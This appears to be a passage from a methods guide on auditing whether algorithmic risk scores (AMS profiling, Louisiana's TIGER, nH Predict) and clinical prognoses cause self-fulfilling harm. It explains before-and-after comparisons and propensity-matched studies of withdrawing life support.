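For this comparison, the auditor runs the launch version of the model on earlier cases, using only information that staff had at the time. The auditor then counts how many people received help at each score in each period. Suppose the hospital in the running example had been treating most patients in both groups, and the figures came out like this:

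| Share of patients treated | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor-outlook group | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Good-outlook group | 95% | 92% | −3 points |

If a general change, such as a shortage of beds, would have cut treatment equally in both groups, it explains 3 percentage points of the fall and the score explains the other 27. Treatment lowers poor-outlook patients' risk by 30 percentage points, so the score would cause about 81 extra bad outcomes per 1,000 of these patients (0.27 × 0.30 × 1,000).

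The subtraction overstates the poor-outlook group's loss if the hospital gives the freed places to the good-outlook group. If treatment falls by 20 points in the poor-outlook group and rises by 20 in the good-outlook group, the subtraction gives 40 points, twice what the poor-outlook group lost. The auditor therefore needs weekly figures on supply. Several periods of data from before launch also help, because they show whether the two groups' treatment rates were already diverging.

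Each type of help needs its own count, because an overall refusal rate can hide a large change in one type. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), reported that UnitedHealthcare turned down 8.7% of requests for admission to nursing and rehabilitation facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same years, its refusal rate for requests of all kinds rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

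The scored records from before launch can also point to inherited self-fulfilment. If only 40% of poor-outlook patients received treatment before the model existed, and 40% receive it now, the launch had no visible effect on their treatment rate. The auditor should then examine how clinicians chose whom to treat before launch, as well as the model.

### Comparing people with similar needs and different scores

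If an organisation has no usable records from before launch, an auditor can compare the help given to people with similar needs but different scores. Showing only that people with poor scores get less help isn't enough, because staff may be reacting to the same facts that produced the score. For example, a doctor may refuse a patient treatment because of failing kidneys without ever having looked at the score.

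The most useful cases are those where the score changed for a reason unrelated to the person, such as a model update or a software fault. Suppose an update raises the score of one kind of patient from 28% to 33%, above the hospital's 30% cut-off, and the share of these patients who receive treatment falls from 85% to 60%. If the share stayed at 85% among patients whose scores hardly changed, the new score is the most likely cause of the fall. The auditor still has to check that the hospital did not issue new guidance for the same patients along with the update.

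### Austria's employment-service algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a model of jobseekers' prospects in 2016. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's supreme administrative court, advisers would have had to use it from 1 January 2021. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes how it would have sorted people into three groups. The high group had at least a 66% chance of working for 90 days within the next seven months. The low group had less than a 25% chance of working for 180 days within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group.

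The AMS meant to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training, on the middle group. It expected the high group to find work without much help and planned cheaper counselling for the low group. A low score could therefore have been self-fulfilling if training would have helped those people and the cheaper counselling did not. The model also learned from past employment records, so any earlier shortage of support for such people would already have been reflected in their low predicted chances.

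The AMS said the model would support its advisers, not replace them. Its guidelines told advisers to discuss each person's wishes, career and reasons for being unemployed. The data protection authority nevertheless prohibited the system in August 2020, and years of litigation followed. Eurofound (2025), the EU agency for working conditions, reports that a federal court ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025 and found that advisers kept full authority over decisions. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* explains that by then the project had ended and the AMS had been forced to delete all the data.

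The compulsory launch never took place, so there is no national before-and-after comparison for Austria. No published figures show how often advisers would have departed from the model's groups. The court's finding concerns what advisers were allowed to do, but an adviser with full authority may still follow the score nearly every time.

### Louisiana's TIGER score

TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. In a 2021 account, LSU says it tested the models by repeatedly fitting them to nine-tenths of the data and checking them on the rest. That tests how well the models predict, but not what happens when officials use them to decide whom to release.

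Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica and Verite News in 2025 that the score was meant to direct counselling, therapy and job training to high-risk prisoners. Officials began using it in parole decisions in 2018, and a law that took effect in August 2024 reversed the original priority by allowing only prisoners with a low-risk score to apply for parole. About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, although some of them would be ineligible for parole anyway. A later ProPublica report describes the rule as still in force and Louisiana as the only state with one like it.

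Before 2024, the score's effect depended on who sat on the board. Some members refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high score, according to former colleagues. Tony Marabella, a retired judge who served until 2024, gave more weight to a prisoner's conduct and completed courses. Alonzo Allen, who had a moderate score, won parole by a unanimous vote in 2021, after one board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. Nearly four years later, he had not broken the terms of his release. Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar record, but the state cancelled his hearing under the new law. These two cases illustrate the rule, but we can't tell from them how many other prisoners would have won parole.

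Prisoners can do little to improve their scores, which depend mostly on past facts such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. There is also now no override at the eligibility stage, so the law guarantees that the score controls access to a hearing. It is harder to say how many people the score keeps in prison. Louisiana paroled 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month in the period after the law took effect. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores, or about 16 a month. Even if the board would have released all of those prisoners, the cancellations would not account for the whole drop of 26 a month. The rest must come from prisoners whose scores kept them from getting a hearing date at all, or from other changes.

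Many other things changed too. The same law requires a unanimous vote and three years of clean conduct instead of one, and the new governor appointed five of the board's seven members. An auditor could separate some of these effects by looking at low-risk prisoners, who face the stricter rules and the new board but not the ban. If their release rate had halved, for example, the other changes might have halved everyone else's rate too, and the ban could explain only any further drop.

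Critics object to using a score that ignores rehabilitation, and they expect it to harm Black prisoners more than others. The corrections department declined to be interviewed. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said the governor's reforms would improve public safety, and the law's author, Patrick McMath, told a Senate committee that the law would make the system more efficient. As with bail, when a prisoner is refused parole, no one can observe whether the score's prediction would have been right.

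### nH Predict and care after hospital

nH Predict compares a patient with similar people in a database of about six million and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. It also estimates how much therapy they will need and where they will go next. The company behind it, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth since 2020 and also works for other insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. A length of stay is not a bad outcome in itself, but predicting it raises the same problem. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the prediction comes true.

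The parties dispute what nH Predict controls. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid. It says that care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, may approve further care but not refuse it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to a doctor employed as a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria and does not rely on the tool. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that in practice the tool determines coverage and that the company disciplines or dismisses staff who depart from its predictions.

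Both sides' accounts allow for the tool to affect when a patient's cover ends without a medical director noticing. UnitedHealth says coordinators use the tool to help choose when to review a patient's case, although they remain responsible for the schedule. Each review can lead to a referral and then a refusal. A prediction of 15 days could therefore end a patient's cover sooner, even if the doctor who refuses further care has never seen the prediction.

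Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman suggest stronger pressure. In 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping stays within 3% of the tool's predictions, and in 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to the total, so if ten patients' predicted stays added up to 100 days, their actual stays had to add up to less than 101. Several short stays could offset a long one, so the target does not prove that the company cut off any particular patient on the predicted day. UnitedHealth replied that the figure was one of several performance measures and that managers did not apply it to individual patients. It also denied that it used a tool to deny care or rewarded staff for doing so.

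Nobody has published an override rate for nH Predict. Former case managers said the company refused most of their requests for longer stays. In 2021 staff complained that medical reviewers had ended payment for patients the staff had marked as not ready to leave, including some on intravenous antibiotics. In the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer qualified, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. A federal judge later called that decision "at best, speculative". Her case was from 2019 and involved another insurer, but it is direct evidence that a medical director once used the prediction in this way.

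The rise in UnitedHealthcare's refusals between 2019 and 2022 is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns requests to enter a facility, while most of the plaintiffs complain that the insurer ended a stay early. The company was also introducing other forms of automation, one of which had raised refusals in testing. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. The two senators' letter gives a refusal rate for nursing-facility admissions of 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, so the rate did not fall after that change. The tool may never have caused the refusals, or staff may have kept the habits they had formed while using it.

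Appeals data leave the overall error rate uncertain because they cover only the refusals that someone challenged. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions on nursing-facility admissions from June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. If every reversal marks a mistake, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong, and the true figure could be as high as 99% because nobody reviewed the other 82%. The widely quoted "90% error rate" of nH Predict has the same weakness. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the lawsuit, which counted only refusals that patients had challenged.

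A better test would use the dates payment ended. An accurate forecast would produce some clustering around the predicted day even if it didn't influence staff, so the auditor would need to compare similar patients whose staff never saw a prediction. If payment ended on the predicted day much more often when staff had seen it, the tool was probably influencing them. naviHealth also runs the tool twice, in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. When the two predictions differ, the auditor could check whether the end of payment tracks the second one.

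Even then, the harm would depend on what patients received instead. The Senate report says UnitedHealthcare approved far more care at home during the years when its refusals rose. It also cites research, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, that found Medicare Advantage patients used less facility care and did at least as well as other patients. Some stays may have been longer than necessary, so an auditor cannot assume that every lost day harmed a patient.

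The case is still open. The court postponed the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage, and the judge gave UnitedHealth until 29 April 2026 to hand over the documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). No court had ruled on that question when Potter reviewed the lawsuit in late September.

### How closely people follow scores

An advisory score may have no effect because staff ignore it, already know the information it provides, or have no spare help to reallocate. Its effect may also vary between caseworkers. Suppose every caseworker used to help 80% of applicants with poor scores, but now half the caseworkers refuse all such applicants and the other half ignore the score. The average falls to 40%, but each caseworker helps either 80% of these applicants or none, so an applicant's chances depend on which caseworker handles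 the file. An auditor should therefore report the effect for each decision-maker, or at least for each team.

Judges have tended to follow risk scores only partly and temporarily. Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) analyzed more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Over time, judges returned to their old habits, so an audit of the first few months would have overstated the lasting effect.

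*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. They made an exception for young defendants, who often score high but whom judges consider less to blame. An average over all defendants would hide this exception.

Caseworkers can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. A software fault in a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused some call screeners to see incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. This suggests that staff can catch errors that conflict with other information in the file. They may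 be less able to catch errors from inherited self-fulfilment, where past refusals shaped both the model and their own experience, because a wrong score may look right to everyone.

There is less evidence about clinicians. Those in the CHARTwatch study disagreed with about a third of the alerts, which shows independent judgement but not what they would have done without the system. The former naviHealth staff, who also had clinical training, said they often disagreed with nH Predict but were afraid to act on their disagreement. Performance targets and managers' reactions may matter as much as whether a policy calls the score advisory.

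### Choosing a method

The best design depends on what the auditor can still change. If the score is already in use and few records exist, the organisation can ask staff to write down a provisional decision before they see the score. The changes they make after seeing it roughly measure its influence, although staff who know the score is coming may think less carefully about their first decision.

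| What the auditor can control | Records that exist | Design that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the score, or who gets the help | New cases that the auditor can follow up | Randomised trial |
| When each site starts using the score | Decisions at every site before and after its start | Staggered launch |
| When staff see the score | Provisional and final decisions | Comparison of the two decisions |
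| Nothing | Old cases that the launch model can score | Before-and-after comparison at each score |
| Nothing | Exact scores and a cut-off that staff apply | Comparison of people just above and just below it |
| Nothing | Scores from two model versions, or a log of faulty scores | Comparison of similar people whose scores differed |
| Nothing | Names of decision-makers who receive cases more or less by chance | Comparison of strict and lenient decision-makers |
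| Nothing | Only current scores and decisions | Agreement rates, which cannot show influence |

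## Comparing patients taken off life support with similar patients kept on it

Once an auditor knows that a prognosis changes who gets help, they need to find out whether the people who lost the help would have done better with it. Researchers have examined this closely for life support. Rajajee, Muehlschlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, put the rate of withdrawal at 40–80% of comatose survivors in the United States. In a few countries, though, doctors hardly ever withdraw life support, so their patients' outcomes give some idea of what happens when treatment continues.

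Almost all of this evidence concerns doctors' judgement and standard clinical tests, and none of the studies below tested a deployed AI score. They are still useful for auditing one, because ending life support has the same effect on a patient whether the prognosis came from a doctor or a model. But they can't show how often an AI prognosis would change the decision.

### How propensity matching works

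Doctors withdraw life support from the patients who seem worst off, so simply comparing them with everyone else exaggerates the harm of withdrawal. Matching instead compares each patient taken off life support with a similar patient kept on it. It is easy to find a patient of the same age and sex, but almost nobody has an exact match on ten characteristics. A propensity score reduces those characteristics to one number, the estimated chance that doctors would withdraw life support from a patient who has them.

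1. List the facts known before the decision that could affect both the decision and the outcome, such as age and test results. Leave out anything that happened afterwards.
2. Fit a model that predicts withdrawal from these facts. This is usually a logistic regression, log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where the x's are the facts and p is the propensity score.
3. Pair each patient who lost life support with the patient who kept it and has the nearest score. Set a maximum gap, called a calliper, and drop anyone who has no partner within it.
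4. Check that the two groups are now alike on every fact in the list.
5. Compare outcomes. The rate of bad outcomes among the controls, the patients who kept life support, estimates the risk under help for their partners.

Two people with the same score can be quite different, such as an old person with fairly good test results and a young person with bad ones. Over many pairs these differences even out, but only for facts included in the model. The method also needs overlap, since a patient whom every doctor would take off life support has no counterpart who stayed on it.

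In an invented example, 100 patients lost life support and 100 kept it:

| Injury | Lost life support | Kept life support | Propensity score | Recover if life support continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 20 | 80% | 5% |
| Moderate | 20 | 80 | 20% | 50% |

Among the patients kept on life support, 41% recover. One-to-one matching produces 20 severe pairs and 20 moderate pairs. Of the 40 controls in these pairs, 11 recover, or 27.5%. This figure is correct for the 40 matched patients who were taken off life support, but it leaves out 60 severe patients who had no match. To cover all 100, the researcher reweights the controls' recovery rates to fit the mix of patients taken off life support, which gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. A study can report both figures, but it needs to tell readers which patients each one describes.

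### Cardiac arrest: withdrawal after 72 hours

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare patients across countries in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. The patients taken off life support came from TTM and TTM2, two international trials of temperature control after cardiac arrest outside hospital. With some exceptions, the trials required full intensive care until a doctor made a formal prognosis, 96 or 108 hours after the arrest. The controls came from a South Korean registry and an Italian study, in settings where doctors rarely or never withdraw life support.

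The team counted only withdrawals that were based at least partly on a poor neurological prognosis and took place more than 72 hours after the arrest. That left 497 patients, with a median time to withdrawal of 143 hours, or about six days. The possible controls were 975 Korean patients and 245 Italian patients.

European guidelines from 2021 list several signs of a poor outcome, such as absent pupil and corneal reflexes, no response in the brain's cortex to nerve stimulation, and a severely abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Under the guidelines, a poor outcome is likely if a patient has at least two of these signs, and otherwise the prognosis is indeterminate. Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two signs.

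The propensity score for the Korean comparison used age, sex, earlier illness, earlier neurological problems, the heart rhythm and cause of the arrest, the time until the heartbeat returned, whether anyone saw the arrest or gave CPR, and the number of guideline signs. The Italian data lacked some of these. Each control also had to have the same number of signs as the patient it was paired with. A good outcome meant that the patient could manage basic daily activities independently after six months, as judged by assessors who did not know which treatment the trial patients had received.

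| | Korean pairs: lost life support | Korean pairs: kept it | Italian pairs: lost life support | Italian pairs: kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two or more signs** | 133 | 133 | 69 | 69 |
| Good outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survived with severe disability | 0 | 20 (15%) | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| **All matched patients** | 298 | 298 | 166 | 166 |
| Good outcome | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) | 0 | 43 (26%) |
| Survived with severe disability | 4 (1%) | 41 (14%) | 2 (1%) | 37 (22%) |

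Among patients with at least two signs, nobody in either group recovered well. Neither did any of the 413 possible controls with that many signs, matched or unmatched. If the true recovery rate were above about 0.7%, a group of that size would very probably have included at least one recovery. Withdrawal did affect outcomes, since the team's reweighted estimate is that 23% of these patients would have survived with severe disability if they had stayed on life support. Whether that is better or worse than death depends on what the patient would have wanted.

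Of all 497 patients taken off life support, one had a good outcome, so the doctors' pessimism looks right 99.8% of the time in the trial records. The reweighted estimates from the full set of matched patients suggest that 17–18% would have recovered well if treatment had continued, which would make the doctors right about 82% of the time.

The harm was concentrated among patients with an indeterminate prognosis, and the study's abstract understates it for them. The abstract reports good outcomes in 18–26% of matched controls with an indeterminate prognosis, but the denominators include all the matched controls. Among these were 150 Koreans and 72 Italians with two or more signs, none of whom recovered. Without them, 55 of 148 Koreans (37%) and 43 of 94 Italians (46%) had good outcomes. A few of the remaining controls had undergone fewer than two of the tests, so doctors knew too little to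 classify them. The abstract's estimate that up to 18% of indeterminate patients might have recovered has the same problem, because its denominator is everyone who was taken off life support.

We can use these rates to estimate how much harm a new prognostic tool could do. Suppose it led doctors to withdraw life support from an extra 100 patients with an indeterminate prognosis, 40% of whom would otherwise have made a good recovery. Those withdrawals would prevent 40 good recoveries. Among patients with two or more signs, 100 extra withdrawals would prevent few or none.

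### Where the comparison could go wrong

Timing could seriously bias the comparison, because the matching variables did not include whether the control was still unconscious when the other patient's life support ended. Most patients who recover well after a cardiac arrest wake within three or four days, but half of the withdrawals came after day six. A Korean patient who woke on day four could therefore be paired with a trial patient who was still in a coma on day six, which would make withdrawal look more harmful than it was. An auditor can avoid this by matching each patient taken off life support with one who was still in a coma the same number of days after cardiac arrest.

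The results by timing are consistent with this problem. Good outcomes were more common among controls for patients taken off life support later (23–30%) than among controls for those taken off earlier (10–15%). But fewer of the patients taken off later had two signs (54% against 71%), so their prospects may really have been better.

Doctors may also have known things that the data left out, such as how frail the patient was or how extensive the damage looked on a scan. In the Korean pairs, 6 of the 18 controls whose predicted chance of withdrawal was under 10% recovered well, compared with 1 of the 26 whose predicted chance was 71–80%. Many of the apparent lost recoveries therefore come from pairs in which withdrawal was unexpected. When doctors withdraw life support from someone with a 5% predicted chance of it, they probably have a reason that is missing from the model. Still, such reasons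 could explain the whole difference only if doctors had picked out, among patients with unclear test results, almost exactly those who could not recover.

Differences in testing could make the harm look too small. Trial patients had a median of four of the guideline tests, Italian controls three and Korean controls two. A Korean patient with one bad result from two tests may have had other, undetected damage, and so may have been sicker than a trial patient who also had one bad result. This also weakens the reassuring result for patients with two signs, because a trial patient with two bad results out of four could be paired with a Korean patient who had only two tests, both bad.

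The controls may not have received full treatment either. Rajajee and colleagues note that doctors in East Asia seldom withdraw life support but quite often decide not to step up treatment, for example by not attempting resuscitation after a second cardiac arrest. Some controls may have died because of such decisions. About 68% of the matched Korean controls and 52% of the Italian ones died, but Lagebrant and colleagues did not analyse the causes of death.

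The team could match only 60% of the patients taken off life support to Korean patients, and only 33% to Italian ones. For patients with a predicted chance of withdrawal above 90%, it found no Korean controls and just nine Italian ones, one of whom recovered well. Reweighting has to use the few available controls to represent everyone else, and the resulting estimates are inconsistent. Using the Korean data, the team estimated that 69 of the 303 patients with two signs would have survived with severe disability, but only 61 of all 496 patients, a group that includes those 303.

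A broader comparison makes a very large effect less likely. The team also matched all eligible patients, including those who were never taken off life support, and found good outcomes in 31–32% of patients whether or not the cohort permitted withdrawal. If withdrawal had prevented 88 good recoveries among the 2,768 trial patients, their rate of good outcomes would have been about 3 percentage points lower. A gap that small could easily be hidden by chance variation or differences in care between countries, but a gap of 10 points would probably have been visible. The estimate of 17–18% is plausible but rough, while the contrast between patients with and without two signs is much better supported.

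### Patients followed without early withdrawal

A study with no foreign controls supports the same conclusion. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. They excluded anyone who was taken off life support in the first four weeks. Of the remaining 101 patients, 33 had a good outcome after a year.

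| Signs of poor outcome in the first week | Patients | Good outcome after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 24 (45%) |
| One | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Two or more | 15 | 1 (7%) |

Of the 71 German patients with one sign or none, 41% recovered well. This is close to the 37% and 46% in the Korean and Italian data, even though every German patient was still in a coma on day three, so patients who woke very early can't fully explain the Korean and Italian rates. But the German rate may itself be too high, because the study left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support, and they tended to be the sickest.

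Goetze and colleagues see their results mainly as evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect. They compared 39 patients who lost life support early with the 101 they followed. In the withdrawal group, 48% had no cortical response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of followed patients with poor outcomes and none of those who recovered. The team also fitted a statistical model to the followed patients and applied it to 30 of the 39. The predicted risk of a poor outcome was at least 90% for 27 of them. The other three had serious illnesses besides the brain injury, which may explain the withdrawals. One of these three was a 36-year-old with a predicted risk of 20%.

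The model is a less independent check than it seems because it includes each patient's best score on a coma scale in the first two weeks. Half of the patients taken off life support were dead by day 11, so they had less time to improve. This problem affects the blood and nerve-response tests less. Their results suggest that these German doctors mostly withdrew life support from patients with very poor signs, whereas about 40% of the withdrawals in the TTM trials involved patients without two recorded signs. The amount of harm may therefore depend largely on how often a hospital withdraws life support when the signs are unclear, which an auditor can count.

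*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach at the Charité hospital in Berlin, where doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days and combined several tests before withdrawing life support. Some patients with poor findings were kept on life support and left intensive care in a coma or an unresponsive state. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. This is reassuring about patients who have already gone weeks without waking, but less so about those taken off life support in the first few days, when some patients who would recover are still unconscious.

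*Burying our mistakes* (Graham, 2020) cites a 2016 estimate by Jonathan Elmer and colleagues that 26% of patients taken off life support before 72 hours would have survived if kept on it, and that 64% of those survivors would have recovered well. Together, these figures imply that about 17% of the patients would have recovered well. Graham applies the estimate to brain injury in general, but the original study was of cardiac arrest patients. Experts who reviewed patients' records for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* also thought that many of those who died after withdrawal would have had some chance of recovery.

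### Traumatic brain injury

Recovery from a traumatic brain injury, such as one from a fall or a car crash, can take much longer. Most hospital deaths again follow a decision to stop treatment. In *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, doctors withdrew life support from 45 of 169 patients, who made up most of the 55 who died. But some patients who look hopeless for weeks improve. UCSF's *Long-Term Prognosis for Some Patients With Severe Brain Injury Better Than Expected* (2021) describes a study of 484 patients with moderate to severe injuries. Within a year of the injury, one in four of those who had been in a vegetative state could say who they were, where they were and what the date was.

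Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, applied propensity matching to TRACK-TBI, a study of patients at 18 US trauma centres. Ninety patients had died after life support was withdrawn, half of them within 5.4 days of the injury. The researchers found matches for 80. The 10 without matches were the oldest and most severely injured group, and all had died within a week.

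The researchers had six-month outcomes for 56 controls, of whom 31 (55%) had died. More than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence, which roughly means they could manage alone for eight hours a day. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024), a press release, gives the figure as more than 40%. If both percentages refer to the 25 survivors at six months, they amount to at least 14% and 20% of the 56 controls. The share of all controls is more useful than the share of survivors, because nobody knows at the time of the decision who will survive. Partial independence is a lower standard of recovery than the one in the cardiac-arrest study.

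Recovery again depended on the predicted chance of withdrawal. About half of the surviving controls with a chance below 27% were at least partly independent after six months. None of those with a chance of 27–70% were, although two reached a fairly high level of independence by 12 months.

Differences between health systems matter less here because all the patients were treated in the same country, but unrecorded reasons for continuing or stopping treatment may matter more. If doctors and a family in Boston keep one patient on life support while others stop treatment for a patient with the same propensity score, the doctors and family who continued may have noticed a small sign of improvement that wasn't recorded in the database. In Korea or Italy, a patient would probably have stayed on life support with or without such a sign. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses, so their results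 are more convincing when they agree.

In a newer study with longer follow-up, Shawn Eagle and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh again matched patients taken off life support with similar patients kept on it. The study included more than 500 patients with severe injuries, treated at one hospital between 2002 and 2018. Troy (2026) reports in *Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury* that about 38% of patients who needed round-the-clock care after three months were partly independent within two years. About 25% made that change between six months and two years, which a study ending at six months would miss, and 13% did so in the second year alone.

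The hospital's owner, UPMC, announced that more than one in three critically ill patients could have become partly independent if they had stayed on life support. That claim appears to rest on the 38%, which describes people who were still alive after three months. Suppose half of the patients who lost life support would have died within three months anyway, and the rest would have been fully dependent at that point. Then 38% of the survivors would be only 19% of all the patients who lost life support. Troy also quotes the researchers' caution that partial independence "still represents a minority of survivors". Because Pittsburgh was one of the TRACK-TBI sites, the two studies may share some patients, so they should not count as fully independent evidence.

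UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) reports that the Pittsburgh researchers looked at IMPACT, a statistical risk score that estimates the chance of death or severe disability from early clinical findings and scans. Some patients with a high predicted risk later became independent. Eagle concludes that such models are not precise enough to decide who could recover. But a few recoveries don't show that the model is wrong, since a correct score of 90% means one patient in ten will do well. An auditor would want to know how many patients with that score recovered when they stayed on life support, and whether any doctors had used the score to decide whether to withdraw it.

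For the most severe injuries, withdrawing life support may make little difference to survival. *Glasgow coma scale-pupils at 24-hours as a reliable marker* describes 36 patients who, a day after admission, still had no eye, speech or movement response and no reaction in either pupil. All of them died in hospital, and 27 met the criteria for brain death, which continued life support cannot reverse. Without knowing how the other nine died, we can't tell whether withdrawal made a difference for them.

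### Brain haemorrhage and do-not-resuscitate orders

After a brain haemorrhage, doctors may limit treatment in stages. Surgeons may decide not to operate, and doctors may write a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order and later withdraw life support. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of such decisions after severe brain injury. In one study of haemorrhage, the odds of withdrawal were about 1.6 times as high for each extra decade of age, and older patients were also less likely to have surgery.

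Matching is harder because some patients who stayed on a ventilator never had a useful operation. They did not get full treatment, so a study that uses them as controls may underestimate what treatment could have achieved. Early DNR orders raise a similar difficulty. A DNR order only means that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the heart stops, but it may also lead them to treat the patient less actively in other ways.

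If the same pessimistic prognosis led to both a DNR order and a later withdrawal of life support, the order is part of the harm being studied. A researcher who matches patients on whether they had an order removes that part from the result. Suppose 40% of patients without an order recover, 20% of those with an order who stay on life support recover, and none of those taken off it recover. A researcher who matched on the order would find a drop in recovery of 20 percentage points, although the prognosis caused a drop of 40. An auditor should therefore record the date of every limit on treatment and start the comparison just before the first one.

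### Differences between hospitals

Patients with similar injuries can face different decisions depending on where they are treated. Graham cites a study of six Canadian trauma centres, where the share of withdrawals of life support that came within three days of admission ranged from 30.4% to 92.9%. When 455 specialists in a Canadian survey read about the same hypothetical patient, about a third expected a poor outcome after a year, a third did not, and a third were neutral. John Kanter, a neurosurgeon interviewed by UPMC, says survival can depend on who is on call.

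Injury severity doesn't fully explain when life support is withdrawn either. Abboud and colleagues describe a study in which age predicted early withdrawal more strongly than severity did. In another, patients over 65 lost life support sooner than younger adults, even though the younger patients met more of the criteria for a poor prognosis.

Such variation suggests that some patients taken off life support would have been kept on it elsewhere. It can't show whether they would have recovered, since some might have died a few days later anyway. But it helps an auditor by providing overlap, meaning similar patients of whom some were taken off life support and others were kept on it. An audit of several hospitals should therefore report how often each one withdraws life support from patients with the same signs, and how soon, before combining their data.

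### How long doctors should wait

*The neurological phoenix* (2026) reports that the 2025 European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest before making a prognosis, to rule out confounding factors such as lingering sedation, and to rely on several tests that agree. Rajajee and colleagues, writing for the Neurocritical Care Society and its German counterpart, also recommend waiting 72 hours, counted from the return of the heartbeat or, if doctors cooled the patient, from rewarming. If the prognosis is still indeterminate, they advise observing the patient for longer, provided this fits the patient's goals.

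The same guideline rates two findings as reliable on their own, namely no pupil response to light in either eye after 72 hours and no cortical response to nerve stimulation on either side of the brain. It treats brain scans and EEG as only moderately reliable, so doctors need a second finding to support them. Even with a reliable finding, doctors should tell families that a poor outcome is "very likely" and acknowledge some uncertainty.

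Its authors also rated the risk that results in the studies they reviewed were self-fulfilling. They rated the risk as high if doctors could withdraw life support freely and probably used the test under study to decide. The rating was moderate if a study restricted withdrawal for at least 72 hours or hid the test result from the doctors, and lower if the study came from a country where withdrawal is rare. They judged this bias to be so severe in studies that predict death that they based their main recommendations on long-term function instead. An auditor could grade the evidence behind a commercial risk score in the same way.

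Seventy-two hours is a minimum, and the German data suggest that testing again later prevents errors. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result instead of the last one within 14 days, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for absent reflexes and from 0% to 10% for EEG. The one patient who recovered well despite two bad signs in the first week had none by the second week. None of the 16 patients who had two or more bad signs in the second week recovered well.

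A formal procedure may also help doctors wait before withdrawing life support. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* found that the median time to withdrawal in the TTM2 trial was 141 hours among patients who had a formal prognosis and 53 hours among those who did not. Doctors withdrew life support from about 36% of each group. The groups are not comparable, though, because patients who died or woke early never reached the formal assessment.

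For acute brain injuries in general, *Timing of neuroprognostication in the ICU* (2025) recommends waiting at least 72 hours, or longer if test results are not yet available. When the prognosis is unclear, it suggests a time-limited trial, in which doctors and family agree to continue treatment for a set period and then review it. Three days may be far too short after traumatic injury. Eagle says patients who later recover well often don't start following commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, although many withdrawals of life support in the United States happen within three days.

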